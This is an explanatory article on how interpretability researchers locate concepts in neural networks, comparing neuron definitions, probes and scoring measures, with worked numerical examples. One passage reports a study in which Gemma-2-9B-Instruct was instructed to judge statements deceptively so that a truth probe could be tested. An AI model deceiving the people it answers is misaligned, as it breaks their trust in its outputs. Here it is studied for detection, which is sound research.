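# Localization of concepts across layers and neurons in neural networks

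## What does it mean to say that a concept is located in a neuron or a layer?

Concept localization is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers take a concept, such as place names, verbs in the past tense or the city of Paris, and look for the parts of a network whose activity is associated with it. The result is usually a ranking of neurons or a curve over layers. People read it as a map showing, for example, that place names are mostly in certain layers and months of the year are in two particular neurons. The meaning of such a map depends on what the researchers counted as a neuron, what they compared the concept with, and whether they only recorded the network's activity or also interfered with it.

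### One token, two kinds of neuron

A neural network calculates with two kinds of numbers. Training fixes the weights, and the network computes the activations anew for each input. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each of which works on the output of the previous one. Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list of numbers for each token.

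Take the token "Paris" in "She flew to Paris". A lookup table first turns it into a vector, which has 768 entries in BERT base, a small language model from 2018, and 4,096 in the larger Chameleon-7B. Each layer then applies two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, here perhaps from "flew to". The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on "Paris" alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

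new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After any layer, it is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers so far have added.

Suppose the stream has only four numbers, and the vector for "Paris" is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.0) when it reaches the MLP block. One hidden unit in the block has a reading vector, say (1, −1, 0, 2). Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.5. The unit then applies a non-linear function to this number. A simple one turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values such as 1.5 unchanged. The unit also has a writing vector, say (0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.6), and adds 1.5 times that vector to the stream. The stream is now (0.5, −0.4, −0.1, 0.9), before the other hidden units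 add their own vectors.

Researchers use "neuron" for both the hidden unit with the value 1.5 and each of the four entries of the stream. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the hidden unit, defined as a pair of vectors, one for reading and one for writing. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a dimension of the vector that represents a word. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for the output of any single dimension of any component. The number of neurons also depends on the definition, since an MLP block typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions.

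The choice matters because a residual-stream dimension may be an arbitrary unit. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. Rotating the hidden units of an MLP block would change the outputs, because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately. By this argument, a search for "the place-name coordinate" of the stream should mostly find the concept spread across many coordinates. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with extreme values. The extremes vanished when they viewed the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates. They tentatively attribute the extremes to Adam, a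 standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate, so these dimensions may stand out for reasons unrelated to any concept.

Saying that a concept is in a layer is also ambiguous. "Place names are in layer 5" may mean that an observer can read them from the residual stream after layer 5, or that layer 5 put them there. Information that a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so what layer 2 added may be just as readable at layer 20.

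### A concept is a contrast

In practice, a concept is a set of inputs labelled as having some property, together with a comparison set of inputs that lack it. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) looked for neurons that encode location names by comparing tokens labelled as locations with all other tokens, including articles, verbs and people's names.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two neurons have the average activations below, and 5% of all words that are not place names are names of people.

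| | Place names | Names of persons | Remaining words | Gap: places against all other words | Gap: places against persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.0 |

Neuron A is much better than neuron B at separating place names from all other words, but it is nearly useless for separating them from names of persons, where B is better. Presumably A responds to proper names in general, or just to capital letters. Both rankings are correct because they use different comparisons, so calling some neurons "the place-name neurons" is an incomplete description unless it specifies what the place names were compared with.

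A narrow choice of examples can mislead in the same way. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed, from the available text, to respond to horse racing. Other researchers then generated new sentences that activated it strongly and found that it responded to racing of any kind.

### Readable, stronger, used

Saying that a concept is "in" layer 5 may mean that an observer can read it there, that it is stronger there than in the rest of the model, or that the model uses it there. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

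To test readability, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that receives the activations and predicts the label. Success suggests that the activations encode the concept, but a probe can also succeed by memorising which words carry which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Careful studies therefore also train probes on random labels as a control. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full 4,096-number state of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, distinguished two kinds of task at every depth. Surface words such as "True" or "and" were enough for that, so the probe's success did not indicate a location. Yet pushing the activations along one axis had its largest single-layer effect at layer 5. The same paper reports the opposite pattern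 in part of another model, BAGEL, where the probe succeeded only in some layers and pushing along a single axis had no effect.

Claims of relative strength depend on a ranking. Lo and colleagues rank all of a model's neurons by how differently they respond to the concept, divide the list into groups of 100 and give each group a concept saliency score based on its position, with 1.0 for the top group. Some group always ranks first, so 100 neurons will score 1.0 even for a concept that the model barely distinguishes.

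The claim that a model uses a concept at some place is causal. It means that changing the activations there changes the model's output accordingly. For example, damping the activations for place names should make the model worse at place names, but not at everything. Philosophers have included use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one criterion, by Harding, which requires that the system use the information in the activations to perform its task.

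Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe reads from a model can differ from the information the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively, and took a probe that detects truth in its activations. They then split the activations into sparse autoencoder features (directions that an auxiliary network learns) and ranked these twice, by how heavily the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's weights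 alone could not have distinguished the first two groups. The experiment covered one layer of one model on a narrow task, and removing even the shared features left most answers unchanged.

### Localized and distributed encoding

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, a paper about the human brain, Magyar and Collins (2014) define two extremes of how neurons can encode an entity. In a local code, activity above some threshold in a single neuron indicates one entity and nothing else. In a distributed code, an observer has to measure several or many neurons to identify the entity. For language models, Sajjad and colleagues use the terms "focused neurons" and "group neurons".

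Yona and colleagues report a case close to fully local representation. They searched for MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one well-known entity across varied prompts, compared with 399 generic prompts. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons for 200 entities were in the first six of 28 layers. Because the comparison prompts were generic, a neuron that fires for every politician could also rank highly for Obama, so the ranking alone could not show that a neuron was specific to him. They therefore multiplied the candidate Obama neuron's activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The test succeeded for 131 of the 200 entities, and the effects were weaker in the six other models they tried.

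A neuron that passes such a test may also respond to inputs that nobody tried. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this as common. The usual explanation, given in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), is that a network with fewer neurons than concepts cannot give every concept an independent direction, so concepts are spread over several neurons and a neuron helps represent several concepts. A high score for place names therefore does not show what else the neuron does, and switching it off may damage those other functions.

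### From grandmother cells to neuron rankings

Neuroscientists argued about this long before language models existed. In 1969 Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT a story about a surgeon who cuts out the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to "grandmother cells". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces how the joke became a serious term, at about the time the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski independently proposed "gnostic units" for complex objects. Barwich treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea, in part because researchers never settled whether it should respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother, which is again the problem of the comparison set.

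Recordings from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients to locate their seizures revived the idea. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, fired for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and, according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, for her written and spoken name. But the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Magyar and Collins objected that patients saw only about 100 people and things in the experiments, far too few to establish that a cell responds to a single concept. Pooling the data, they estimated that most cells respond to roughly 6 stimuli in 10,000. If a brain stores a million concepts, a figure they use for illustration, then the number of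 concepts active at once multiplied by the number each cell responds to is about 600, whereas the simplest grandmother-cell theory implies 1.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga defend concept cells against a recent proposal that some of them track visual resemblance, and contrast the sparse code of the hippocampus with more distributed representations in the neocortex. A concept cell can also go undetected if the experiment leaves out the stimulus it responds to. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 86 concept cells among 314 selective units, and notes that any of the unresponsive units might have qualified if the patients had seen the right picture.

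Researchers had found individual neurons in artificial networks that responded to sentence length or sentiment before anyone ranked neurons systematically. Dalvi and colleagues introduced a procedure for doing so in 2018. They trained probes for linguistic properties on a translation model and a language model, both with pre-transformer architectures, and ranked neurons by their weight in the probe. Months of the year were represented by a couple of neurons, whereas locations were spread across many. The ten words that most activated one of the month neurons were the names of nine months and "presidential".

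The ranking separated more informative neurons from less informative ones, but not sharply. A probe for English parts of speech, retrained on only the top 10% of the translation model's neurons, reached 89.1% accuracy, against 93.5% with all of them. With the bottom 10% it still reached 80.6%. Giving each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6%, so much of what these probes picked up may have been the identity of the word. Switching off the top linguistic neurons hurt translation less than switching off neurons whose activity recurred across separately trained models, so the neurons that best encoded linguistic properties were not the ones the model relied on most to translate.

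### What people want the maps for

Interest in locating concepts is partly scientific and partly driven by worry about safety. Elhage and colleagues hope that reverse-engineering language models will explain their present safety problems and perhaps help to anticipate those of more powerful ones. Some researchers want to control a model's behaviour by editing it. Sajjad and colleagues describe how researchers changed translations from present to past tense by altering a few neurons, and how others updated or erased single facts. Auditors would like to check a model's activations for signs of deception, or for reliance on gender or race. Lo and colleagues were interested in removing undesirable concepts.

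These uses require different kinds of map. An auditor who wants to detect a concept can use any activations that reliably accompany it. An editor needs neurons that the model uses. Removing a concept also requires that no other part of the model can take over. When Lo and colleagues removed from small language models the half of the neurons that ranked highest for location names, the models regained the concept after a few rounds of retraining.

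## How is a single neuron scored for a concept?

To score neurons for a concept, researchers run a model on labelled text and record every neuron's activation on every token. They then reduce each neuron's activations to one number that expresses how closely they go with the labels. The methods for this last step can give very different answers for the same recordings. Six invented neurons, three in layer A and three in layer B, make the differences easier to follow:

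| Neuron | Mean on concept tokens | Mean on other tokens | Standard deviation | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B1 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The standard deviation is the spread within each group of tokens, which for simplicity is the same in both groups.

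### Differences of means

The quickest score is the one in the last column. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call it "Probeless", because it needs no trained probe. Some concepts have more than two labels, such as grammatical number in a language with singular, dual and plural. For these they compute the neuron's mean activation q(z) for each label z and add up the gaps between all pairs of labels:

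score = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|.

With two labels this is just the difference of the two means. It ranks the six neurons B1, B2, A3, B3, A1, A2.

B1 ranks first even though its activations vary so much that they are of little use for classifying any single token. If activations follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between B1's two means would misclassify about 40% of tokens, compared with about 11% for A1, which ranks fifth. The formula leaves out this spread. It also favours layer B because activations there are larger, a bias researchers try to correct by rescaling.

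With more than two labels, a neuron that singles out one label can also get the same score as a neuron that separates them all. With three labels, the sum depends only on the highest and lowest mean, so a neuron with the means 0, 0 and 6 and a neuron with the means 0, 3 and 6 both get a score of 12.

### Scores from trained probes

Dalvi and colleagues took their scores from the weights of a linear probe. Such a probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability for each label. Training minimises

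−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²,

where the w are the weights and the two λ terms penalise large ones. A neuron's score for a label is the absolute value of its weight. To rank neurons for a whole set of labels, they first take the neurons with the largest weights that together make up a small percentage of each label's total weight. They then raise the percentage step by step, and neurons enter the ranking in the order in which they turn up.

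A large probe weight does not always mean an informative neuron. If the six example neurons vary independently and follow bell curves, the best weight for each without penalties is its difference of means divided by its squared standard deviation. That gives 31 for A1, 15 for A3, 2 for both B2 and B3, 0.4 for A2 and 0.08 for B1, so B1 comes last despite having the largest difference of means. A1 has a larger weight than A3, the better separator, largely because A1's activations vary on a smaller scale and need a larger multiplier. Multiplying A1's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights in the model by ten would leave the model's behavior unchanged but reduce A1's probe weight to 3.

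Neurons that duplicate each other cause more trouble. The squared penalty splits the weight between two exact copies of an informative neuron, so each can rank below a less informative neuron that has no copy. The absolute penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the copies, so their ranks are arbitrary. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties as a compromise and chose their strengths by hand.

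Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found this cumbersome and error-prone, and automated the choice. For each pair of strengths they computed

0.5 × (accuracy with top neurons − accuracy with bottom neurons) − 0.5 × (accuracy lost through the penalties)

and kept the pair with the highest value. The rule deliberately prefers penalties that make the top of the ranking look much better than the bottom. When they then report that the top 20% of BERT's neurons give 90% accuracy on parts of speech and the bottom 20% only 17%, part of that gap comes from the selection, even though they measured it on fresh text. (Their neurons are dimensions of the vectors that each layer outputs, not MLP neurons.)

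One can avoid weights altogether and choose neurons by how well they predict the label. The direct way is to train a probe on each neuron alone, keep the best neuron, then train a probe on that neuron together with each of the others, and so on. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, calculate that choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way would take on the order of 38,400 probes for a single grammatical property. They found a shortcut. For each label v, they fit one multivariate Gaussian to the activations h, with a list of means μ and a matrix Σ of variances and covariances. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

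P(v | h) ∝ P(v) · N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ).

To get the probe for any subset of neurons, one deletes the entries of all other neurons from μ and Σ. This requires no retraining, so a greedy search takes little compute. At each step, the search adds the neuron that most improves predictions on held-out data.

In the example, where the neurons are independent, the search picks A3 first and A1 second. If A1 were only a noisy copy of A3, it would add nothing, and B2 would come second. The greedy ranking therefore lists neurons that complement each other, and a neuron can rank low just because a similar one was already picked. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that, on average over 36 languages, 35 of 768 dimensions were enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property. Two dimensions of multilingual BERT largely separated English past tense from present tense.

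*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) points out that the method assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that picking neurons one at a time leads to a good set. The one-at-a-time assumption can fail when two neurons are informative only together. The Gaussian assumption can fail badly. Adding a neuron to a set can never reduce the information the set contains about a label, but *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that the Gaussian probe's estimate of this information sometimes fell when a neuron was added. Antverg and Belinkov found cases where the probe was less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

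That baseline matters for any probe-based score. On Latin, the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reached slightly over 65% accuracy, averaged over properties, but always guessing the most common label also gives 65%. They preferred to report mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label, which was roughly zero.

### Treating the neuron itself as a classifier

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used each neuron's activation directly as a prediction, without a probe. They represent a concept by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that do not. For each sentence, they keep only the neuron's highest activation on any token, which reduces the effect of sentence length, and they rank the sentences from highest to lowest by that value. The neuron's score is its average precision. To compute it, they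 take each sentence that contains the concept, find the share of sentences ranked at or above it that contain the concept, and average these shares.

Suppose the ranking is concept, other, concept, other, other. The share of concept sentences is 1/1 at the first concept sentence and 2/3 at the second, and the mean of these is an average precision of 0.83. A neuron that ranks all concept sentences above the others scores 1.0. Suau and colleagues call neurons with high scores "expert units". They searched the outputs of all four linear maps in each transformer block, not only the MLP neurons. The largest version of GPT-2 they tested has 414,720 of these outputs.

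How easily a neuron qualifies as an expert depends on the comparison sentences. For 1,344 concepts, such as "note" in the sense of a reminder, the comparison sentences did not contain the word, so a neuron could qualify just by detecting it. For another 297, they contained the same word in a different sense. The researchers chose the score thresholds at which the number of concepts a model had "acquired" best matched its performance on standard benchmarks. These were 0.997 for the easier set and 0.985 for the harder one. At those thresholds, the large GPT-2 had acquired 15% of the concepts in the easier set and 3% in the harder one. These percentages reflect the strict thresholds more than what the model represents, since in another model, RoBERTa-large, almost all of the easier concepts had some neuron with a score above 0.90.

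Average precision also depends on how many comparison sentences there are, so scores are not directly comparable between concepts with different proportions of positive to negative sentences. If every "other" sentence in the small ranking above appears twice, the average precision falls from 0.83 to 0.75, although the neuron has not changed. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022) reused this score in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* and deliberately took more negative than positive sentences, because sentences without a concept vary more.

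The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not have this property. It is the probability that a randomly chosen concept token activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen other token. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron is useless and 1.0 that it separates the groups perfectly. In the small ranking it is 5/6, or 0.83, before and after the doubling. For bell curves with equal spread, it follows directly from the table:

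AUC = Φ(difference of means / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A3 scores 0.98 and A1 0.96, while B1 gets only 0.64. The drawback of ignoring proportions becomes visible with rare concepts. If one token in 1,000 is a place name, a neuron that fires on every place name and on 1% of everything else has an AUC of about 0.99, but about ten out of eleven tokens that activate it are not place names.

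Searching hundreds of thousands of neurons also inflates the best score. With 100 sentences of each kind, the best of 414,720 neurons that responded independently and at random would reach an AUC of about 0.69. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit of 17 language models, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) selected the neurons that best separated a concept and then tested them on new data. In a representative model, the gap between the means fell from about six standard deviations to about two, and several concepts did no better than made-up ones. A high score means little unless researchers compute it on examples they didn't use to find the neuron.

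### Selectivity indices

Research on image classifiers often uses a measure borrowed from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, computed a neuron's mean activation for each class of image and then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the mean for the class that activates the neuron most and μ_rest the mean for all others. The index is 0 if all classes activate the neuron equally and 1 if only one class activates it at all. Under the name CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity), researchers also compute it for a class of their choice.

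The measure assumes that activations are never negative, which was true of the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. Many language models use activation functions that allow negative values, and residual-stream dimensions can also be negative. A neuron with a mean of 1 on the concept and −0.9 elsewhere would score 1.9/0.1 = 19, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

Even with positive activations, the index can miss most of what a neuron encodes. For example, suppose there are ten equally common classes and a neuron's activation is always 1 for the first class, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. The activation identifies the class exactly, providing 3.3 bits of information, but the neuron's selectivity is only (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33. A neuron that is active for one class and inactive for the rest has a selectivity of 1.0, the maximum, but provides only 0.47 bits. Morcos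 and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low, and they repeated their analyses with mutual information. Their main conclusions still held, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. Training with batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, lowered the neurons' selectivity and raised their mutual information.

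*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) uses constructed data to show that CCMAS can differ greatly from what people mean by selective. In one case, a neuron responds to only one image, which belongs to a class of 100. Because its mean activation for all other classes is zero, its CCMAS is 1.0, the same as for a neuron that responds only to those 100 images. In another case, a neuron responds strongly to every image, but each image in one class activates it slightly more than any image outside that class. Its CCMAS is 0.06.

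Gale and colleagues found similar problems in real neurons when they examined AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on about 720,000 images that it classified correctly. For the hidden neuron with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its supposed class. Another neuron scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

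Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most can be just as misleading. One neuron looked like a monarch butterfly detector, with a CCMAS of 0.92 and 59 butterflies among its top 60 images. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the data, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate the neuron at all. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers contain no object detectors. The 99% figure is a harsh standard, however, because butterflies were so rare. Even if only 1% of the other images exceeded the threshold, they would outnumber the butterflies nearly six to one. The 5% figure is better evidence against calling the neuron a butterfly detector.

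For the six neurons, the measures so far give:

| Neuron | Difference of means | Probe weight | CCMAS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 31 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| B1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| B3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The clearest mismatch between separation and CCMAS is in A1. It separates the two groups almost perfectly and A2 barely separates them, but A1 has a lower CCMAS because it also activates strongly on ordinary tokens.

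### Counting how often a neuron is active

Studies of multilingual models mostly use a different approach, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced as language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and counted how often each MLP neuron had an activation above zero. This gives a probability pₖ for each language k. They divide these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the result:

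LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ.

Entropy is high when the values are spread evenly across languages and low when they are concentrated in a few. With seven languages, a neuron that is active equally often in all of them has an entropy of 1.95, the maximum. A neuron that is active on 60% of Japanese tokens and 5% of the tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.23. Tang and colleagues treat the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific.

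Dividing by the sum removes information about how active a neuron is. A neuron that fires on 0.6% of Japanese tokens and 0.05% of the others also gets 1.23, although it is almost always inactive. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a minimum activation probability, set at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of the tokens of at least one language. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same percentile to exclude neurons that are inactive everywhere, which would otherwise trivially reach a low entropy.

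*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as "language-specific" for each of them if its score is low enough. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and on no others has an entropy of 0.69, well below the 1.23 of the Japanese neuron above. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, probably because the two scripts share characters.

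LAPE is still in use, for instance in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). Its main weakness is that it records only whether each activation is above zero. If we treat the concept tokens and other tokens of the six-neuron example as two languages, A3 is active on practically all tokens of one and 93% of the other, while A2 is active on 84% and 79%. Both neurons have an entropy of 0.69, almost exactly the maximum for two languages, although A3 separates the two groups best of the six neurons and A2 separates them worst.

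*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the full distributions instead. For each pair of languages, one draws a histogram of the neuron's activations in each and measures the area that the two have in common:

overlap = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv.

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. It is 0.13 for A3 and 0.92 for A2. The method then splits the languages into two groups in the way that minimizes the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. If that overlap is below a threshold, the neuron counts as a language neuron for the smaller group.

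The overlap method also finds neurons whose activations for one language lie apart from the rest but below zero. Common activation functions let small negative values through, and the next layers can use them. The overlap method and LAPE differed most for English. Tang and colleagues had found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, and suggested that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. In the newer Llama-3.1-8B, altering the English neurons found by the overlap method affected the model's English, while altering those found by LAPE had no measurable effect. At least some of the scarcity of English neurons may therefore come from how LAPE scores them. However, the overlap score doesn't distinguish between higher and lower activations, so a neuron can count as an English neuron because it is least active for English.

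### Neurons that prefer middle values

When a concept is a quantity, the natural score is the correlation between a neuron's activation and that quantity. Wu and colleagues tested how this choice affects the search for number neurons. Neuroscientists have described neurons in the brain that respond most to a particular number and less to smaller and larger ones, so a plot of their activity is bell-shaped. Language models would differ notably from the brain if they only had neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily with the number.

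They gave 17 models, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, sentences of the form "The number is 17" with numbers from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of the MLP neurons. They then ranked the neurons by linear correlation with the number. The best neuron in each model reached a correlation of between 0.68 and 0.98 on held-out numbers. None of the selected neurons had a bell-shaped response.

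Correlation can miss a neuron whose activation rises and then falls as the number grows. If a neuron has activations of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 for the numbers 1 to 5, it responds to the number, but the correlation is zero because the rise and the fall cancel out. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons again by how well a quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall, predicted their activations on held-out numbers. They called a neuron bell-shaped if the curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36. All 17 models had such neurons, which made up between 0% and 43% of each model's 30 best neurons. They were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families and rare or absent in most Qwen models.

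Some of these neurons might only recognise particular digits, so the researchers also tested the same numbers written as words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the bell-shaped neurons' responses to "17" and "seventeen" had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, so they seem to track the quantity to some extent. The percentages depend on the cut-offs and presumably on the range of numbers tested, since a neuron that peaks at 60 would appear to rise steadily in a test that stops at 40.

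### Scores based on the model's output

All of these scores compare activations with labels. Another family measures how much a neuron contributes to the model's output while it processes the concept. Wu and colleagues used the most common version, gradient times activation, to find neurons for Chinese and English:

score = mean of |a × ∂L/∂a|,

where a is the neuron's activation and L the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the loss would change if one changed the activation slightly. Multiplying it by a gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if one switched the neuron off. One backward pass through the model yields the gradients for all neurons at once, whereas switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take as many separate runs.

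The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the activation goes from its current value to zero. Suppose the loss is 1 − a when the activation a is below 1 and zero otherwise, and the neuron's activation is 3. A small change in activation doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient and the score are both zero. But switching the neuron off would raise the loss from 0 to 1. Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether a neuron helps or hurts. A neuron that matters for all text, for example because it supports grammar in general, will score highly for Chinese unless its score is compared with those for other languages. In the audit, replacing this score with a difference of activations changed which of the two languages appeared to have its own neurons.

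*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) measures the change directly, but with one run per neuron instead of one for each neuron and sentence. It averages the last-layer vectors of 2,000 example sentences into a single "concept vector" and feeds this into the model as if it were a token. It then sets an MLP neuron's contribution to zero and scores the neuron by the total absolute change in the log-probabilities of a chosen list of words that stand for the concept, such as hateful terms.

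The shortcuts have drawbacks. Kavuri and colleagues convert the output of the neuron's own layer straight into word probabilities, so the score leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's contribution. The averaged vector also comes from the end of the network, so it is unlike the vectors the first layer normally receives. They tried the method only on the large version of GPT-2, and their test for hate speech consisted of switching off ten neurons and looking at ten sentences.

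### Sanity checks for the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 of the available measures to see which work well. It considered the reverse task, judging how well a proposed concept describes a given neuron. Most measures work in both directions because each compares one list of activations with one list of labels.

One example is a neuron that fires for pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of activating pictures that show the concept is 1.0 for both "pet" and "animal", so this score does not penalise a description that is too broad. The share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron is 1.0 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so this score does not penalise a description that is too narrow. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the neuron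 by the number that do at least one of the two. It gives 1.0 only to "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the missing labels test, they took the correct concept for a neuron and randomly deleted half of its labels, as if someone had described the neuron too narrowly. In the extra labels test, they added random labels until there were twice as many. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in each test. They ran the tests on neurons from image and language models in eight settings, and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

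In a separate experiment they used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. There they checked whether a measure gives correct pairs of neuron and concept higher scores than incorrect ones, with 1.0 as the best possible result. The results for the measures most relevant here were:

| Measure | Score drops with missing labels | Score drops with extra labels | Known neurons | Verdict |
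|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 | pass |
| AUPRC (concept predicts activation) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 | pass |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 | pass |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 | pass |
| Inverse AUPRC (activation predicts concept) | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.69 | borderline |
| AUC (concept predicts activation) | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 | fail |
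| Inverse AUC (activation predicts concept) | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 | fail |
| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 | fail |
| Share of activating inputs with the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 | fail |
| Share of concept inputs that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 | fail |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, usually estimated by average precision. The F1-score combines the two shares in the last rows into one number. Of the 18 measures, only the five marked as passing passed. The score for expert units appears to correspond to the inverse AUPRC, which failed only on idealised neurons that were active for exactly half of the inputs. The AUC described earlier, with the activation as the predictor, corresponds to the inverse AUC.

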